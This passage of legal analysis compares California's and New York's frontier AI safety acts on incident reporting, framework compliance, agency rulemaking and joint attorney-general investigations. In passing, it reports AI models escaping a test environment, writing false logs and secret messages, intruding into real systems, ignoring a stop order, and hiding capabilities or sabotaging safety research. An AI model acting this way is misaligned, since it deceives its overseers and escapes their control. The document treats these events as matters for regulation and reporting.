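That leaves the question of increased risk. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers limited "certain categories" of incident to those that actually cause harm. They did not add that limit to deception, which suggests they wanted to hear about some dangerous behavior before anyone got hurt. If the narrow reading of "materially increased" required an event close to mass death, this item would give very little warning. But OpenAI ran the test because it already knew its models could hack, so someone arguing for a report would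 have to show that the false logs or the escape revealed a danger beyond the one OpenAI was measuring. The case for reporting is stronger than Cal OES's brief statements suggest, but a court could reasonably reject it.

Three similar cases at Anthropic would be easier to decide. Kyla Guru, a policy manager there, told the hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found three in which a mistaken internet connection let its models enter real organizations' systems. She described basic hacking techniques and no attempt to deceive Anthropic. On those facts, the cases would not meet even the first element.

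Comments from people who shaped the act do not settle the dispute. Scott Wiener wrote the act, and a press release from his office on the California State Senate website lists "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents. But the release describes an earlier draft that required "safety and security protocols", a term lawmakers dropped when they narrowed the bill. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion.

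Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that OpenAI has since asked for the California act to "be amended to expand safeguards". The request fits the view that the present act has a gap, but OpenAI has an interest in that view, because if the act has no gap, the company might have missed a deadline.

From January, James will have to apply the same list to any new incident. New York's original text would probably have made an event like the Hugging Face intrusion reportable. According to DLA Piper, it covered autonomous behavior that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, if either provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require an injury. A developer could argue that New York's lawmakers chose to leave such events out when they replaced the original list. Bonta would not face that argument,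 although his act contains the same deception item.

### Honest mistakes in public statements

Both acts excuse a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's own framework if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The only difference is that California's exception uses "does not apply" and New York's uses "shall not apply", which has no practical effect.

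The two states used to differ much more. New York's December version prohibited only statements that a developer "knowingly" made, and it had no good-faith exception. A careless false statement would therefore have broken only California's law, whereas now it breaks both. The December version also mentioned omissions. The new text does not, but leaving out a fact can still make a statement misleading.

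It remains unclear how the exception applies to a company, which knows things only through its employees. Suppose Fernhill's press officer had asked a manager whether the outside test had taken place, and the manager had carelessly answered yes. The press officer's statement would have been honest and based on a sensible check, but the safety team knew the truth. The wording permits judging either the press officer alone or the company as a whole, including the manager's carelessness and the safety team's knowledge. Judging the whole company is more likely to make companies check their claims, but it would leave the exception with little use in a large company, where somebody usually knows the truth.

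Neither act specifies who must prove good faith. The evidence would be in the developer's own emails and drafts, so a court might well expect the developer to produce it. A developer that learns of its mistake but leaves the statement online will also find it harder to argue that the statement is still reasonable.

The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misunderstands its own framework may be excused for saying it complied, but not for failing to comply.

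### Complying with one's own framework

Neither act says how closely a large frontier developer must follow its framework to "comply with" it. The ban on false statements covers only material ones, but the duty to comply has no such limit. On a literal reading, missing one day of testing is a violation, though the penalty should be lower because the lapse is minor. On a narrower reading, a developer violates the act only if it departs from a firm commitment in a way that affects how it manages catastrophic risk. Fernhill's missing test is a violation on both readings. If Fernhill's framework had merely described outside testing as its usual practice, an attorney general would first have to show that this was a promise.

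The first public dispute about this duty arose within six weeks of the California act taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

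The disputed passage concerns safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for a model that combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work for a long time without human help. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so it considered the safeguards unnecessary. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

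Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored the California bill, disagreed that the text was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. This argument has merit, because a framework is of little use to the public if the company can wait until a product is ready to explain what it meant.

OpenAI's reply gives it a defense if a framework means whatever its author reasonably intended, and evidence that OpenAI had applied the two-part test internally before February would strengthen that defense. OpenAI's intentions matter much less if the framework means what an informed outsider would understand from the published text. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and an attorney general could urge the same approach here. But a framework is not a contract, and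 a court might hesitate to penalize a developer for breaking an unclear promise.

It also matters whether the safety report clarified the framework or changed it. A clarification leaves the old duty as it was, whereas a material change would have obliged OpenAI to publish and justify a new version. Describing the two-part test as a change would also imply that, under the old text, high cybersecurity risk was enough on its own to require the safeguards.

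Even on OpenAI's reading, the facts were in dispute. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and said it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove that the new model lacked the relevant ability. In court, however, the attorney general would normally have to prove the violation. If the framework required only a reasonable assessment, careful proxy tests might satisfy it even if their results turned out to be wrong.

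Bonta's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It appears to have announced no action over the release since then, so the dispute has produced no official reading of "comply with". The lack of announced action does not mean the office accepted OpenAI's explanation, because an attorney general can decline a case for other reasons, such as a lack of staff.

### Why the same framework can mean different things in each state

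A developer normally publishes one framework for both states, so Bonta and James will read the same promises. Neither act specifies how to interpret them. According to the committee's analysis, California's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the act.

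Lawyers interpreting the statutes can consult definitions and records of earlier drafts. A company's framework may come with neither. A term such as "high" risk means whatever the company meant by it, and another developer may use the same word for a different level of danger. The best evidence of that meaning may be in the company's internal drafts and past decisions, which only one of the two attorneys general might have obtained.

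Fernhill's framework promised that outside evaluators would test any "substantially modified model" before release. Suppose they had tested a nearly finished version in January, and Fernhill had then trained the model for another two weeks before releasing it. Bonta might accept the January test because the final version differed little from the one tested, while James might insist on a test of the exact version that customers received. Fernhill would then have broken the law only in New York, even though both states impose the same duty to comply with that sentence of the framework.

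James could also argue that a framework is itself defective under New York's words "in detail" if it makes a promise too vague to show which version needs testing. Bonta would have a harder time making that argument. A developer in either state might respond that a term is too vague to enforce, but that is a constitutional argument, separate from the question of what the term means.

Fernhill can avoid much of this uncertainty by specifying which version evaluators must test and which changes require a new test. It can revise this wording itself, unlike the statutory terms, and one revision would apply in both states. But precise promises are easier to break, so a company worried about penalties has a reason to leave them vague.

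## Finding out who can fix the meaning of a term

Fernhill can rewrite an unclear promise in its own framework, but it cannot decide what "loss of control" means in a statute. In New York, DIGIT could settle the meaning by adopting a rule, but no office in California has a comparable power. A lawyer with a disputed term should look first for a regulation, then for informal guidance, and finally consider how a court would read the statute's text.

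### New York's power to make rules

The act authorizes DIGIT to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". This authority is broad enough for DIGIT to define "loss of control", decide whose knowledge starts the 72-hour period, or list what a framework must contain to describe something "in detail". A valid regulation has the force of law, so James would have to accept DIGIT's definition even if she preferred a broader one.

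DIGIT also "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements. Examples in the New York State Senate's text include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to DIGIT. A developer would have a weak argument that this wording lets DIGIT consider requirements but not impose them, because an office needs no statute to consider an idea, and the Future of Privacy Forum treats the sentence as part of DIGIT's rulemaking power.

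DIGIT could not use its rulemaking power to rewrite the act. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature, which had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on such restrictions. A DIGIT rule requiring yearly independent audits could be challenged on the same ground, since lawmakers removed that requirement in March. A rule requiring developers to send DIGIT the results of audits they already commission would be much safer, because the act expressly mentions extra reporting.

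It is less clear whether James could seek penalties for breaking a new reporting rule. Her power covers documents required "under this article". If DIGIT demanded a follow-up report 30 days after each incident, she would say the report is covered because the rule was made under the article. A developer would answer that the article itself requires no such report.

### What New York has done with the power

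DIGIT appears not to have proposed or adopted any rule under the act by early December 2026, which readers can check in the State Register, the weekly publication where New York agencies must announce proposed rules. When Hochul announced the registration drive in September, she said her administration was considering further safety measures but named no specific rule, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026). She appointed Marc Gilman, a former general counsel of a compliance software company, to lead the act's implementation as DIGIT's first full-time hire. Kaitlin Asrow, who heads the Department of Financial Services as acting superintendent, said DIGIT was building a process for examining frameworks. That process could produce working standards well before DIGIT issues any rule.

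DIGIT is unlikely to have a rule in force before Fernhill's accident, so on 1 March Fernhill will probably have only the statute to rely on. The codified section on rules, the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. An ordinary proposal must then stay open for public comment for at least 60 days, so a rule proposed in January could not take effect before March. DIGIT could act faster by adopting an emergency rule, but it would have to justify the emergency, and the rule would expire after 90 days unless DIGIT renewed it.

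The department is also asking questions about AI in its older field, consumer finance. On 3 December it requested information on AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks for customers of banks and other financial firms (Faridi, 2026, *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks*). The request does not interpret the RAISE Act.

The department's record suggests how it might write a rule. DWT notes that the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. Its cybersecurity regulation requires financial firms to report certain incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. DIGIT could draw on the department's experience of judging when a firm has made a determination, but it could not find a meaning for "reasonable belief" there, because the cybersecurity deadline doesn't use that test.

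### What registration can settle

Registration is the only subject on which DIGIT can start making choices without first issuing a rule. The act lets it prescribe the form and content of the disclosure statement. Bot Mutiny reported that the portal is behind a login, so the public cannot read the instructions. A registered company may therefore know of official interpretations that its competitors' lawyers have not seen.

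The instructions will have to deal with some careless drafting. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it. It must also list former owners of "such owner", but the act doesn't specify who that is. The act also penalizes anyone who operates a "large frontier model", which it does not define, without a current statement. The drafters almost certainly meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

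An instruction on the form can specify which owners Fernhill should list, but it cannot make a company that falls outside the statutory definition a large frontier developer. Under New York's administrative procedure law, forms and instructions are not rules if they are merely explanatory and have no legal effect of their own. If an instruction in practice imposed a new duty, a developer could argue that DIGIT should have adopted it as a rule.

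Fernhill could also petition DIGIT for a declaratory ruling, a formal answer on how a statute or rule applies to stated facts. Such a ruling binds the agency that issues it unless a court sets it aside. But DIGIT could refuse to answer, and might say that James should answer the question because she enforces the reporting duty. It is also unclear whether a ruling from DIGIT would bind her.

### What California's offices may decide

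Cal OES can set up the channel for incident reports and review them. According to DWT, California's act does not give the agency overseeing it broad authority to make rules. Cal OES can say what it thinks "loss of control" means, as it did in effect when it said the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable, but the act gives it no power to adopt a binding definition.

The Department of Technology can only advise on definitions. Each year it makes recommendations to the legislature about the terms that decide which companies the act covers. Those terms are among the clearest in the act, and the department has no similar assignment for "loss of control", "discovering" or "materially".

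### Accepting a federal standard instead

The California act expressly lets Cal OES adopt regulations on only one subject, federal reporting standards. DIGIT has the same power. Either office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal document does not have to require reports to the state.

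A developer that wants to use a designated standard must declare this to the state office. It then satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and it violates the state act if it fails to meet that standard. Voluntary federal guidance would therefore become enforceable under state law against any developer that chose it. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the regulation. The office must revoke the regulation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

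Suppose federal guidance asked for reports within seven days of a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Cal OES could probably designate that guidance, because seven days is stricter than California's 15. DIGIT would find designation harder to justify, because seven days is more than twice New York's 72 hours. If Fernhill had opted in to the standard in California, its report on the laboratory accident would have been due on 8 March 2027. Reporting on 20 March would then have broken California's act, whatever "discovering" means. Fernhill would still have had to report to New York by 4 March.

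In New York, a developer that uses a federal standard must also send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES might learn of an incident later than DIGIT, or only from the federal government.

Designating a federal document could indirectly settle what a disputed term means. If the document defined "loss of control", a developer that had opted in could use that definition to decide what to report. Neither office appears to have designated anything yet, and without a federal law like the two state acts, there may be little to designate.

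### Why neither attorney general can write the rules

New York's act gives rulemaking power to DIGIT. Attorneys General James and Bonta can each bring civil actions under their state's act, but neither act gives them rulemaking power. California's original consumer privacy law and New York's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds for children both required the attorney general to adopt regulations, so a court would probably treat the omission from the frontier AI acts as deliberate.

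Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules on chatbots and on AI used for consequential decisions, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. James's new unit can only press for such rules. Its work includes developing policy proposals, according to EconoTimes, but DIGIT or the legislature would have to adopt them.

Either attorney general can still publish informal guidance. Bonta's office issued a legal advisory in January 2025 on how existing California laws apply to AI. Companies can learn from such guidance what the office is likely to pursue, and a developer that follows it can more easily argue that a public statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But guidance cannot add a duty to the act, and a later attorney general may withdraw it.

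California further restricts guidance by banning *underground regulations*. A state agency may not issue, use or enforce a rule of general application that interprets the law it enforces unless it has formally adopted the rule with public notice and comment. The ban applies even if the agency calls the rule a guideline, bulletin or manual. Anyone can ask the state's Office of Administrative Law to determine whether a document violates the ban.

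In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court applied the ban to a labor agency's written policy on wages for ships' crews working off the coast. The policy was void because the agency meant it to apply generally but had not adopted it as a regulation. The agency could still enforce the underlying wage orders, which the court interpreted for itself.

Under *Tidewater*, Bonta should not announce and then apply a general policy of treating every ignored stop order as a loss of control under the frontier AI act. He may argue for the same reading in a complaint against Fernhill, because a position taken in one case is not a general rule. One exception covers guidance that states the only legally tenable reading of a statute, but it helps little with a term that two competent lawyers read differently. Another exception can protect confidential criteria for investigations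 and settlements, but developers would not see those criteria.

New York also requires agencies to adopt general rules formally, but its exception for explanatory statements gives them more room to issue guidance. In October 2024, for example, the Department of Financial Services wrote to financial firms about AI-related cybersecurity risks and said the letter imposed no new requirements.

### How much weight a court gives an agency

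The leading California case is *Yamaha Corporation of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha had taken musical instruments from its California warehouse and given some away outside the state. The tax board said Yamaha owed tax on them, relying partly on published summaries of its lawyers' opinions. The California Supreme Court held that a court must decide for itself what a statute means, and that the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances. When an agency makes a regulation under power delegated by the legislature, however, the regulation binds courts if it is within that power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose.

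Under *Yamaha*, a court reviewing an agency's interpretation considers whether the agency knows more about the subject than the court does and whether the agency's reading is likely to be right. Technical subject matter favors the agency, as does evidence that senior officials considered the question carefully or that the agency has held the same view for a long time.

Under this test, a court would probably give little weight to Cal OES's view of the Hugging Face intrusion. An official stated that view at a hearing held before METR published its findings on secret messages and false logs, when the office had been handling incident reports for less than a year. If Bonta sued over a similar incident, the developer could still argue that the state office in charge of reports had told the public that such events were outside the act. That argument would not stop Bonta from winning, but it might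 persuade a judge to choose a low penalty.

New York's closest counterpart is *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Company* (1980), a dispute over lost earnings under the state's no-fault car insurance law. The state's highest court explained that judges defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation when the question requires knowing how an industry operates or evaluating factual data, but owe it much less deference when the question is purely one of reading the statute. The court gave no effect to the insurance superintendent's regulation because it conflicted with the statute. The superintendent's department later became part of the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT's parent agency.

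Under *Kurcsics*, DIGIT's views should carry more weight where applying a term requires technical knowledge, such as deciding whether two further weeks of training make a model "substantially modified". They should carry less weight on "reasonable belief", a phrase judges interpret all the time. "Loss of control" could fall into either category. DIGIT would say that deciding when a model is out of control requires an understanding of the safeguards around it, while Fernhill would say that the words are ordinary English. Fernhill would find it harder to defeat a formal definition adopted under DIGIT's express rulemaking power than a letter or an answer on a website.

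The US Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) ended much of the deference that federal courts gave to federal agencies, but it does not control how California or New York courts interpret state law.

### Using a New York rule in California

If DIGIT adopts a detailed definition, it may be the only official one in either state. Lawyers in California will want to cite it, because the two acts share most of their wording.

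Suppose that before Fernhill's accident, DIGIT had adopted a rule that a model is out of control whenever it ignores an order to stop and someone is hurt. Fernhill's report would be late in New York, and Fernhill would have little basis for disputing that. In California, Bonta could cite the rule as a considered reading of the same words by an office with technical staff. Fernhill would reply that DIGIT does not administer California's act, so *Yamaha* gives a court no reason to defer to it, and that a rule written in 2027 cannot show what California's legislature meant in 2025. A court could adopt DIGIT's reasoning if it found it convincing, but would have no duty to do so.

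A narrow rule would produce the opposite conflict. If DIGIT limited the term to models that nobody can stop, Fernhill would not have to report the accident to New York, and James would have no claim if the report came late. Bonta could still sue on the broad reading and point to the California legislature's instruction to read its act liberally. Fernhill would then cite New York's rule, probably to show that its own reading was reasonable. Showing this might reduce the penalty, but the good-faith exception would not excuse a late report.

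Bonta could not avoid these arguments by announcing that his office will follow DIGIT's rules in every case, because without formal adoption the announcement would probably be an underground regulation. DIGIT's rules are more likely to influence California through developers. A company that publishes one framework for both states will write it to meet New York's rules, and California's act then obliges the company to comply with what it published. If DIGIT required frameworks to say which version of a model evaluators must test, Fernhill's answer would bind it in California too.

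### Whether detailed rules are a good idea

New York's lawmakers gave the best argument for detail when they wrote in the act's preamble that "standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary. Without common definitions, companies can use the same word for different dangers, and neither the public nor an investigator can easily compare their disclosures. Hochul also complained that the December version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but she sought a narrower statute and did not ask for a long set of regulations.

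John Bailey takes the opposing view in the American Enterprise Institute's report, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, so states should begin by requiring disclosure. If a rule specified today's tests for hacking ability, those tests might soon measure nothing useful, yet developers would still have to run them. Business groups in Colorado have raised more practical objections to the rules proposed there, asking for more time to comply and warning of conflicts with existing laws.

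Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective policies by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting. They think the California act is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence for later decisions.

Bailey's objection is much stronger against rules on testing than against rules on reporting, because tests change with the models. A short New York rule on whose knowledge starts the 72-hour reporting period would make clear when developers must report and would be unlikely to go out of date. DIGIT could leave testing methods to the companies until it has read enough frameworks and incident reports to know which methods work.

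Some New York lawmakers may not wait for that evidence. A proposal called RAISE Act 2.0 would give regulators more authority to scrutinize model development and require audits by state-licensed auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). Passing it would avoid the *Boreali* objection because the legislature itself would have restored the audits.

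## Running a joint or a parallel investigation

Bonta and James can investigate Fernhill together even if they disagree about what "loss of control" means. In a multistate investigation, attorneys general share work and evidence, but each can still sue, settle or drop the matter alone. In a parallel investigation, each office builds its own case. Modern joint consumer protection cases began in the late 1970s, and by 2021 they were producing 25 to 35 settlements a year, according to *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*, a history by the National Association of Attorneys General. Neither frontier AI act requires the two offices to cooperate.

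### First contact

Staff lawyers, rather than the attorneys general, start most multistate investigations. Reuters' *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a guide for companies, explains that assistant attorneys general discuss new problems on weekly calls and at conferences. A whistleblower, a news story or a run of complaints then prompts closer work. One state's investigation can also become a joint one when that state finds the same practice affects people elsewhere.

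Suppose James's new unit learns in late March 2027 that Fernhill reported its laboratory accident late. An early call to Bonta's office could save months, because Fernhill's staff all work in San Francisco. Small teams gain the most from sharing. Kelley Drye's *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2022) reports that Brian Frosh, then Maryland's attorney general, called joint investigations a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources.

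James might still prefer to start alone. Her claim over the late report is simple, and a partner could slow it down. She might also worry that California will go easy on a local company. *Multistate Advocacy*, a set of law school materials from Open Casebook, includes an exercise in which a senior official from the target company's home state expresses hope on a strategy call that the investigation will not become a "witch-hunt". California's office will often face suspicion of favoring local companies, since several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters there.

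First contact has failed if James's lawyers learn from Fernhill, and not from Bonta's lawyers, that California has already served a subpoena.

### Whether the states can exchange incident reports

The two offices can begin an ordinary consumer case by comparing complaints. In a frontier AI case, the most useful early evidence may be a confidential incident report, and the two acts have different rules on who may receive one.

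James does not automatically receive Fernhill's report. The law firm Alston & Bird says New York's original text would have sent it to her, but the final version sends reports to DIGIT instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, DIGIT only has to "consider" passing reports to James.

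DIGIT may also send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The act does not limit this phrase to New York bodies, and it gives the need to coordinate with other agencies as a reason to share. DIGIT can therefore send Fernhill's report to Bonta.

California's list of recipients is narrower. The section on incident reports, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, lets Cal OES or Bonta send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The last phrase most naturally means California's own agencies, because lawmakers named the federal government separately and would probably have named other states if they had meant to include them.

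| Document | From California to James | From New York to Bonta |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Probably not allowed | Allowed at DIGIT's discretion |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Probably not allowed; only people with a specific need to know may see it | Allowed at DIGIT's discretion |
| Report from a developer's safety employee | Probably not allowed | The New York act has no rule on such reports |

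Bonta could argue that he may share reports more widely. The section provides that he "may" send them to the listed recipients, but it doesn't expressly bar him from sending them to others. California's public records law also lets an agency give an exempt document to another government body that agrees to keep it confidential, without losing the exemption. But a cautious office would hesitate to rely on this argument, because the act requires both Bonta and Cal OES to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sending reports.

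This imbalance matters most when a developer reports to only one state. If Fernhill reported an accident only to New York, DIGIT could alert Bonta, but if it reported only to California, James might never find out. The states' yearly statistics could give her a clue. Cal OES must publish its first figures on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and DIGIT's first report is due a year later. If California's figures for 2027 showed more incidents than New York's, James would have a reason to ask questions, although the extra incidents might involve models with no link to New York.

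Narayan proposes sharing reports over an existing platform for financial regulation, which he says New York could do without new legislation. He is concerned about models that laboratories use internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. New York's text supports the proposal, since it covers internal-use summaries as well as incident reports. The proposal would help James much less, because a secure channel does not give Cal OES the legal power to use it. California would probably have to amend its act first. A platform for financial regulators might also exclude attorneys general, in which case Bonta would need separate access.

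Public records laws also complicate sharing incident reports. New York exempts these reports from its own records law, including those that DIGIT has sent elsewhere, but that exemption does not apply in California. California's act protects reports that developers submit to Cal OES, but not a New York report in Bonta's files. He could probably withhold it under California's general exemption for the attorney general's investigative files. DIGIT should still get his written promise of confidentiality before sending the report.

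Both offices can avoid most of these difficulties by asking Fernhill for the reports. The exemptions keep the public from getting copies from the state, but they do not stop an attorney general from demanding Fernhill's own copies. The sharing rules are therefore a serious obstacle mainly at the start, when neither office wants Fernhill to know it is under investigation.

### Agreements to keep information secret

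Before the offices exchange drafts or legal theories, they normally sign a *common-interest agreement*, which records that they share a legal interest and will keep each other's work secret. They do this because showing a confidential legal memorandum to an outsider can destroy its protection in court.

The agreement cannot protect more than the law allows. In *Ambac v. Countrywide* (2016), New York's highest court limited the common-interest rule for lawyer-client communications to cases where the parties are in litigation or reasonably expect it. If Bonta's and James's lawyers exchange memoranda about Fernhill before they reasonably expect a lawsuit, they may have to disclose those memoranda later. They should wait until they do expect one, and record their reasons.

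Such agreements can also become controversial themselves. The Washington Times (2016) reported that a critic called the states' agreement "a sweeping cloak of secrecy" when New York, Massachusetts and the US Virgin Islands were investigating Exxon Mobil in 2016 over its statements on climate change. An Illinois official cited the agreement as one of several reasons for refusing part of a public records request, according to an earlier article in The Washington Times (2016).

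The offices need a separate agreement with the company that specifies who may see its documents and what happens if someone requests them under a public records law. Reuters advises companies to seek this protection early because some states' records laws require much more disclosure than others. Fernhill will want the stricter state's confidentiality rules to apply in both states.

James has a strong reason to sign the agreement if she wants evidence that only Bonta has. An office that wants to sue within weeks has a reason to stay out, because negotiations over confidentiality can take a long time. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023* reports that speakers at a panel of attorneys general in late 2022 named these negotiations among the causes of delay, along with disagreements among the states. If the two offices are still exchanging drafts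 of the agreement after two months, they are in practice running parallel investigations.

### Choosing who leads

A large group of states usually chooses one or more lead states and an executive committee, which runs the investigation and negotiates for the rest. The national association helps with administration but does not choose targets or decide how a case ends. California and New York would not need a committee unless Illinois joined under its own frontier AI law or other states joined under their general consumer protection laws.

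Bonta and James could divide the work by subject. If they do, Bonta should lead on whether Fernhill reported its accident late, because his claim needs more evidence. James can prove a late report from two dates, since Fernhill confirmed the incident on 10 March and reported it on 20 March. Bonta has to prove that Fernhill discovered the incident by 4 March, so he needs the logs and internal messages from the days before. If James led, she might have enough for her own claim and stop before collecting that evidence.

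Elysa Dishman, a law professor, explains in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* (2020) that joint cases let many states benefit from the work of a few. This saves public money, but it also gives each office a reason to wait for another to pay for the investigation. Shirking is easier to see with only two offices, though neither can order the other to assign more lawyers.

Crowell & Moring's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process* reports that attorneys general at a May 2024 conference said executive committees sometimes divide settlement money unfairly and should communicate more consistently with the companies they investigate. An office that expects to be outvoted may prefer to work alone. Warning signs include missed calls, decisions one office announces without discussion, and contradictory letters to the company.

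### Demanding and sharing documents

Each office issues demands under its own state's law. Bonta can issue investigative subpoenas under California's Government Code. James would probably use section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business. The two subpoenas can contain the same questions, so that Fernhill collects its documents once and uploads them to one database that both offices can search.

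The list for Fernhill might include:

- the machine and model logs from 27 February to 20 March;
- messages about when to report the accident;
- both states' incident reports and every draft of them;
- the contract and correspondence with the outside evaluators;
- drafts of the announcement that Fernhill had followed its framework in full.

These documents are legally easier to share than the incident reports that Cal OES holds. Section 11180.5 of California's Government Code lets the attorney general cooperate with other states' agencies and give them investigative documents that they agree to keep confidential. Bonta could therefore subpoena Fernhill's copy of its California report and share it with James, even if Cal OES could not send her the original.

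A joint demand prevents Fernhill from giving the two states different accounts of what it knew on 1 March. It also reduces Fernhill's costs, because Fernhill has to negotiate the limits of the demand only once. Reuters advises companies to narrow requests to particular issues, dates and employees, and to avoid or delay broad collections of electronic files.

The disadvantage is that each office tends to add its own questions, so the combined request may be much larger than either state needs. James could prove her claim over the late report with a handful of documents, so she might reasonably ask for those alone and let Bonta pursue the rest. The shared process has broken down if Fernhill uploads a document for one state and refuses to show it to the other, or if an office stops adding its interview notes to the database.

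### Agreements that suspend time limits

Neither frontier AI act sets a deadline for suing, so each state's general limits apply. California probably allows only one year, the usual limit for penalties owed to the state, while New York probably allows three. Bonta would therefore have to sue by 15 February 2028 over the test that Fernhill skipped on 15 February 2027, while James could wait until February 2030. If Bonta missed his deadline, he could still bring his claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which have a four-year limit.

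Attorneys general usually deal with such deadlines through a *tolling agreement*, in which the company agrees that time during an investigation won't count toward the deadline. Fernhill might sign one to avoid an immediate lawsuit while it still hopes to persuade both offices to drop the case. It would probably sign a separate agreement with each state.

The shorter limit gives Bonta a much stronger reason than James to insist on an agreement, and it makes a slow joint investigation riskier for him. If Fernhill refused to sign in late 2027, Bonta would have to sue alone or give up the penalty for the missing test. James's lawyers should therefore treat a refusal as an early warning that the joint investigation may end, even though their own deadline is years away. Fernhill could also offer to sign with only one office, hoping to separate them.

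### Negotiating together and filing separately

When the offices have enough evidence, they present their findings to the company and discuss terms. Fernhill would gain from negotiating with both at once, because a settlement with Bonta does not stop James from suing. Dishman points out that companies fight harder, or refuse to settle, when they expect another enforcer to bring a similar case. With a joint offer, the company need not fear a separate case from any state that signs, so the offer may bring better terms.

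A joint investigation can also produce one workable set of promises. For example, Fernhill could agree with both offices on which version of a model outside evaluators must test. Otherwise, Bonta and James might interpret that point differently. Kelley Drye warns that divisions among states can leave companies with competing definitions.

The late report is the most likely cause of a split between James and Bonta. Her claim over it is strong, while his depends on an undefined word. Bonta might drop his claim in return for firmer promises on testing, but James would have little reason to drop hers. They could settle the shared claims together and let James pursue the late report alone.

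Private meetings are a more worrying sign. In the Open Casebook exercise, the company hires a former attorney general, who asks his old office for a meeting without the other states. Such a meeting may be harmless if the office tells its partners. If it doesn't, the next thing they hear may be that the office has settled separately.

Even a successful joint negotiation normally ends in separate documents. According to NAAG's *About Multistate Enforcement Actions and Settlements*, a settlement with 40 attorneys general means 40 agreements, typically filed in each state's own courts where its law requires a filing. Federal court is the usual alternative when the states are enforcing a federal law. NAAG's example is the 2021 opioid settlement with Johnson & Johnson, which the participating states filed separately. Alabama, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Washington and West Virginia did not join and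 pursued or resolved their claims on their own.

To settle with Fernhill, Bonta would probably file a complaint and an agreed judgment in a California court. James could do the equivalent in New York, or accept an *assurance of discontinuance*, a written promise to stop the conduct, made without a court order. If Fernhill later broke its promise, Bonta could ask a judge to enforce the judgment. If James had accepted an assurance, she would have to start a case, in which the breach would count as evidence that Fernhill had violated the law.

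### Three earlier cases

California and New York have sued together, and they have also reached separate settlements over the same conduct.

On 11 June 2019, California, New York, seven other states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Manhattan to block the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint, two of the country's four largest mobile phone companies. James and California's attorney general at the time, Xavier Becerra, led the case. More states joined, but Mississippi, Colorado, Nevada and Texas settled before the trial began in December. The remaining thirteen states and the District of Columbia lost on 11 February 2020, when the judge in *New York v. Deutsche Telekom* allowed the merger.

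Of the two leaders, New York then announced within a week that it would not appeal, and California settled in March for promises on low-cost plans and jobs, plus up to $15 million toward the coalition's costs. The partnership had survived four departures and a full trial, so a joint case can continue after a member leaves. But the states were enforcing a federal antitrust law, and one judge could decide the whole dispute, an option the frontier AI acts do not offer.

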